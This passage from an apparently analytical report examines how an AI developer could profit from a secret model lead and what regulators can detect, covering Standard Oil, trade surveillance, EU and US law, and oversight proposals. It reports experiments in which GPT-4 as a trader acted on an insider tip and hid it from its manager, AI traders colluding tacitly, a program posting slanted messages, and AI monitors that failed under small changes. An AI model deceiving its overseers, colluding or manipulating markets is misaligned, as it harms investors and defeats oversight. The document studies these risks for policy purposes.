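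All of this damage came from AI that anyone could use. Students left Chegg because they could ask ChatGPT themselves, often for free, and Chegg's lost revenue mostly became savings for students rather than income for OpenAI. A privately held model could not have hurt Chegg in this way, because its owner would have had to offer students a finished service and would probably have charged for it. The record shows that AI can ruin a company quickly, but it contains no case of a developer using a secret model to take the company's place.

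### Standard Oil

Standard Oil is the best-known example of one firm taking over an industry with the help of lower costs. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded it in 1870, when it was one of many companies refining crude oil into kerosene for lamps. By about 1879 it controlled roughly 90% of American refining.

Standard Oil had won most of the industry before it built a few very large, efficient plants. According to the business historian Alfred Chandler, its refining cost fell from 0.534 cents a gallon in 1884 to 0.452 cents in 1885, after it moved production into them. Its profit nearly doubled, from 0.530 to 1.003 cents a gallon.

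Transport was more important in the early years. Around 1870 a railway agreed to carry Standard's oil for $1.65 a barrel, when the official rate was $2.40. In return, Standard promised 60 carloads a day, which let the railway run whole trains of oil and use its wagons more efficiently. The discount of 75 cents a barrel came to almost 2 cents a gallon, about four times what it cost Standard to refine a gallon in 1885.

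In early 1872 Rockefeller joined the South Improvement Company, a secret scheme in which railways would raise everyone's rates but give members rebates, including a payment for each barrel their rivals shipped. Public protests ended the scheme before it carried any oil, but while the threat lasted, Standard Oil bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland. Standard later bought or built most of the pipelines that replaced the railways.

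Economists still disagree about how much of Standard Oil's monopoly was due to efficiency. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard gained it mainly by helping the railways maintain their own cartel, and that the railways rewarded Standard by making transport more expensive for its rivals. If they are right, cheap refining alone would not have given Standard its monopoly. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the railways' control over transport would be control over chips, cloud computing or the only good model its competitors could buy.

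Standard Oil took about nine years to dominate one industry, even though it could buy its competitors with little government interference. Its share of refining fell to roughly two-thirds by 1911 as companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew around new oilfields in Texas. That year the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up. Consumers had gained, since the price of kerosene fell from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in 1885, partly because crude oil became cheaper.

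### Who would get the gains

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, warned in June 2026 of a different kind of takeover, in which companies lose the value of what they know rather than losing customers. In an essay quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"*, he described a few AI systems taking all the economic returns while the knowledge of whole industries becomes a cheap commodity. He thought politics would not allow this and wrote that there was "no societal permission" for AI to hollow out entire industries.

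Nadella wants companies to build their own AI systems around their private data, so that they can change models without losing what they have learned. Microsoft would profit, because it sells the cloud computing and tools they would need. It was also OpenAI's biggest financial backer, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*. In March 2025 Nadella had said that models were becoming commodities, which is almost the opposite worry.

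There is some evidence that his remedy can work. That June, the hedge fund Bridgewater tested leading models on six document-analysis tasks, and they scored under 80% even with instructions written by its experts. It then trained an open-weight Chinese model on examples its experts had labelled, which scored 84.7% and cost about a fourteenth as much to run.

Many economists expect bottlenecks to spread the gains from AI more widely than Nadella fears. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth depends less on what people can do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. The cost model gives the same result. When AI makes 30% of an industry's work ten times cheaper, that work's share of costs falls from 30% to 4%. The other 96% goes to the owners of factories, land and licences and to people whose work AI can't do.

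Competition also spreads the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. But that is an average over the whole economy, and one owner can still make a fortune, as Rockefeller did when he became the richest person in the world.

The bottleneck argument gets weaker as AI and robots learn to do more of the work. If a reached 0.99, a developer whose AI made that work ten times cheaper would cut its costs to about 11% of the old level. A rival whose model made it only five times cheaper would cut its costs to about 21%. The developer could sell at a price that would bankrupt the rival and still make a large profit while its lead lasted.

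## What regulators can detect and require

Regulators can see almost every trade on a stock exchange but very little of what AI developers do with unreleased models. Some ways of profiting from a private lead in AI are therefore much easier to detect than others.

### Following a suspicious trade

Suppose, as in an earlier example, a developer shorts $50 million of a software company's shares and then launches a product that makes the share price fall 10%. Surveillance programs look for unusual trading before large price moves. This sale would be a tenth of a day's trading volume, so it would probably attract attention.

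American investigators could then search the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders, cancellations and trades in American shares and listed options. Regulators set it up after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. They had taken nearly five months to publish a full account of the crash.

Splitting the sale among ten brokers would not hide it, because the database gives a customer the same code at every broker. Using ten companies with different owners on paper would work better, since each would have its own code. Investigators would then have to link the companies through shared bank accounts, addresses or internet connections, or through the timing of their trades. One set of well-timed sales could be a coincidence, but that would be unlikely if the same ten companies bet correctly before five launches.

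Position reports show what a trader owns. A company that controls at least $100 million of American listed shares, including its own investments, must publish a list of them every quarter. But the list isn't due until 45 days after the quarter ends, and it leaves out short positions.

A trader can also bet on shares without owning them. Archegos, an investment firm that managed the money of its founder, Bill Hwang, did this with swaps. In these contracts, a bank pays the trader any gain on a share and collects any loss. The banks held the shares, so Archegos did not appear as a shareholder, and each bank knew only about its own contracts with the firm. Archegos's collapse in March 2021 cost banks over $10 billion, and in 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation. American regulators have received reports of such swaps since November 2021, but the reports go into a different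 database from share orders.

Schemes that cross markets are harder to follow. SEBI could compare Jane Street's trades in Indian bank shares with its options trades because it regulates both markets. In the United States, the SEC oversees shares, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees futures on share indices. If part of a scheme takes place abroad, investigators also need help from foreign authorities, which can take months.

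### What order records leave out

EU rules require investment firms to report which algorithm chose a trade. But each firm makes up its own codes for its algorithms, so regulators can't tell from the reports whether two firms' algorithms run on the same AI model.

Order records also don't show why an AI agent placed an order, as Ren and colleagues point out, and the agent's own explanation may be false. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4 received an insider tip while acting as a trader. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid this from its manager. Repeating a decision may not reveal the reason for it either, because in another experiment leading models made the same choice on identical inputs only 50–96% of the time.

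The records are least useful for detecting coordination between firms. None of the studies in Ren and colleagues' survey documented it in a live market. In the earlier example of tacit collusion, two traders each bought 2.5 million shares, when competition would have led each to buy 3.33 million. A regulator would see two firms placing ordinary orders. To recognise the collusion, it would need to know how many shares they would have bought if they were competing, and that depends on their private forecasts. It could look for the short bursts of aggressive trading with which the programs punished each other, but honest traders also trade aggressively when they receive news.

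Reading the agents' reasoning would not reliably solve this. In a pricing experiment in the survey, the model whose explanations best matched its behaviour still set prices above the competitive level.

Regulators are trying to use AI themselves. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority receives a billion rows of data a day, and its chief executive said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). But AI monitors in one simulated market relied on names that gave away each agent's role. When the experimenters removed the names, the monitors' detection scores fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simpler program outperformed them.

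### When nobody intended the manipulation

American manipulation law depends heavily on what a trader meant to do. Spoofing, for example, is illegal only if the trader already meant to cancel the order when placing it. At Michael Coscia's trial, his programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. If a program had discovered the same trick by trial and error, prosecutors would have had no such witness.

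EU law puts more weight on the likely effect of a trade, and British law is similar:

| What the program learned to do | American law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Place large orders and cancel them | Prosecutors must prove intent to cancel | A likely false signal to other traders can be enough |
| Push a price up to attract followers | Usually requires a purpose of inducing others to trade, or fraud | A misleading signal or an artificial price can be enough |
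| Post false messages | The firm must have known or been reckless | It is enough that the firm ought to have known |
| Trade cautiously alongside a rival | Lawful without an agreement | Generally lawful without an agreement or deliberate coordination |

Nobody told Byrd's trading program to mislead anyone, but it learned to post slanted messages. An American court might still find a firm reckless if it gave such a program a social media account, rewarded it only for profit and ignored what it posted. An EU regulator would have an easier case, because it would only have to show that the firm ought to have known the messages were misleading, though criminal cases in the EU generally require intent. EU countries must set the maximum fine for a company that manipulates markets at 15% of its annual turnover or more. For a developer with revenue of $44 billion, 15% is $6.6 billion, far more than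 it could have made in any of the earlier examples of manipulation.

An effects test is also hard to apply, because a regulator would have to prove that a price was artificial without knowing the share's true value. The experimenters knew that value when their simulated speculators pushed a $104 share to $108. Real traders could insist that they had paid $108 because they expected good news.

Neither system deals well with tacit collusion. Goldstein told a 2026 European Central Bank forum that authorities detect human collusion by looking for explicit communication or shared intent, and that AI may collude without either. Traders who buy fewer shares than they would if they were competing are not sending an obviously false signal, and no law requires anyone to trade aggressively.

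### Proposals for dealing with learned conduct

American law could judge manipulation by its effects too. But honest orders also move prices, and firms might trade less if they risked punishment for every unexpected price move. The legal scholar Yesha Yadav argued in 2016 that intent, negligence and strict liability all fit algorithmic trading badly, partly because even careful firms can't predict everything their programs will do.

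Regulators could instead punish firms that fail to test and supervise their programs. EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms and to be able to shut them down. The EU's markets regulator holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others. But firms can only test for misconduct they have thought of, and a supplier may update a model after the test. A developer that traded only its own money through a broker might also fall outside some of these rules, though the ban on manipulation would still apply.

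Managers could be personally liable if AI trading goes wrong. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be responsible for such failures. Liability gives managers a reason to be careful, but they could also be punished for AI behaviour that no test would have revealed.

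Another approach is to change the AI itself. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, suggested studying whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Instructions alone may not be enough. In the GPT-4 experiment, even the strongest instruction not to trade illegally did not quite eliminate insider trading. Separate software that checks each order is more reliable. In a test described by Ren and colleagues, such a system blocked all 36 unauthorised orders and allowed all 8 valid ones. But it checks whether the agent has permission to trade, so it can miss manipulative trades that the agent is authorised to make.

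Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide "kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. These would limit the damage from a bubble but would not stop collusion that never causes a crash.

### AI laws and internal models

AI-specific laws focus more on models on sale than on internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the main American and European texts as they stood in January 2026.

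The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but it defines "putting into service" to include a developer's own use. Kwon and Casper therefore consider its coverage of internal models unclear. The Act's introductory text suggests that a model does not count as being on the market if the developer uses it purely internally, the use is not essential to a product or service for others, and it does not affect people's rights. A model used only for the developer's own trading might meet those conditions, unlike one that ran the developer's coding tool.

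The Act's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, asks developers to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. But developers owe regulators a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. They also decide what level of risk is acceptable and when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Small daily improvements to an internal model could add up to a large change without triggering a new assessment.

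California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define "extensively". The state does not receive test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for it to check the summaries. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is nearly identical on these points but also requires large developers to register.

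These laws hardly cover the economic harms in question. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as help with biological weapons, a model escaping control, or an unsupervised cyberattack or theft. An AI's theft of $2 billion of cryptocurrency could qualify. But under the law, a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, so the $2.2 billion that investors in Emulex temporarily lost would not count. Sales that an industry lost to a cheaper competitor would not count either.

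The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes serious harm to "society as a whole". The code of practice mentions economic security and concentration of power among the risks developers should consider. But the four risks every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. The last could cover a large campaign to mislead investors, but not trading on better forecasts.

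### What financial authorities have said

The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also warned that models could collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it.

A year later, Breeden (2026) wrote to Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. In her June speech she said existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate when AI traders copy each other.

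The warnings were more urgent by November. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall had again raised the possibility of collusion between trading agents. The Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

These warnings mostly concern many firms using similar AI, which is almost the opposite of one developer having a better model than everyone else. They are also based on simulations and reasoning, not known cases of AI manipulating a market. Financial regulators have even less reason to stop a developer from displacing existing firms. Rathi said of the FCA, "Our role is not to protect incumbents", and welcomed challengers that use AI to grow quickly.

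### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews would follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

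The accord is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). An auditor with access to unreleased models could confirm how large a developer's private lead is, which outsiders can't do now. But the auditors' job is to monitor model safety, so they would have no particular reason to look at the developer's brokerage accounts or at how it treats customers that compete with it.

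### What a listed developer must disclose

Anthropic has had to meet American disclosure rules since it listed its shares in November 2026. A listed company must describe its business and main risks, report important lawsuits and publish audited accounts. Those accounts must include trading profits but don't have to list each trade.

A public company generally has to report a line of business separately once it accounts for 10% of the company's revenue, profits or assets. For a company with revenue of $44 billion, the revenue threshold is $4.4 billion. The $94 million that a developer might make by betting against twenty companies before a launch would be about 0.2% of that revenue, so it could easily go unnoticed within a larger figure for investment income. A trading business as large as Jane Street's would be big enough to require separate reporting.

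Listing on a stock exchange does not force a developer to reveal its best internal model. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can. A developer that only described its products might not violate the rule, but it could if it told investors its public model was the strongest it had while its staff used a better one.

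### Apollo's proposals

Stix and colleagues recommend five measures that developers could adopt for internal deployment. They had two dangers in mind: an AI system escaping control, and a company gaining power unnoticed. The measures would detect some of the conduct in question better than others:

| Proposal | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals) before internal use | A model that might deceive its developer while trading | Manipulation the developer wants |
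| Restrict who can use internal models, and for what | An employee using a secret model to trade privately | Projects that managers have approved |
| Create an internal oversight board and team | A department starting a trading or foreclosure scheme on its own | A plan the company's leaders support |
| Tell government agencies about a model's abilities and safeguards before internal use | How large the private lead is | How the developer makes money from it |
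| Prepare emergency plans with governments | Little, though they could speed up the response | Conduct that never looks like an emergency |

Most of these measures protect a company from its staff or its AI. They are much weaker against a company that chooses to exploit its lead, because the company would run the checks itself. Reporting to government is the exception, but it would work best if the agency receiving the reports shared them with financial and competition regulators. If the SEC knew that a developer had a model far better at forecasting than anything on sale, it could look more closely at the developer's trades. California's law lets the state pass the confidential summaries it receives to federal agencies, but those summaries cover catastrophic risks.

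Stix and colleagues' proposals would add least in an industry takeover, because customers and competitors would notice the new firm anyway. A report on the model's abilities would mainly give the government an earlier warning.

Employees may be the best source of information about what a developer does with a secret model. SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks, but market manipulation would rarely qualify as one. The SEC offers a stronger incentive by paying whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so a $100 million case could earn an employee $10–30 million. But Anthropic's employees held an average of about $44 million in company equity when it listed, so a scandal could cost them more than the reward.
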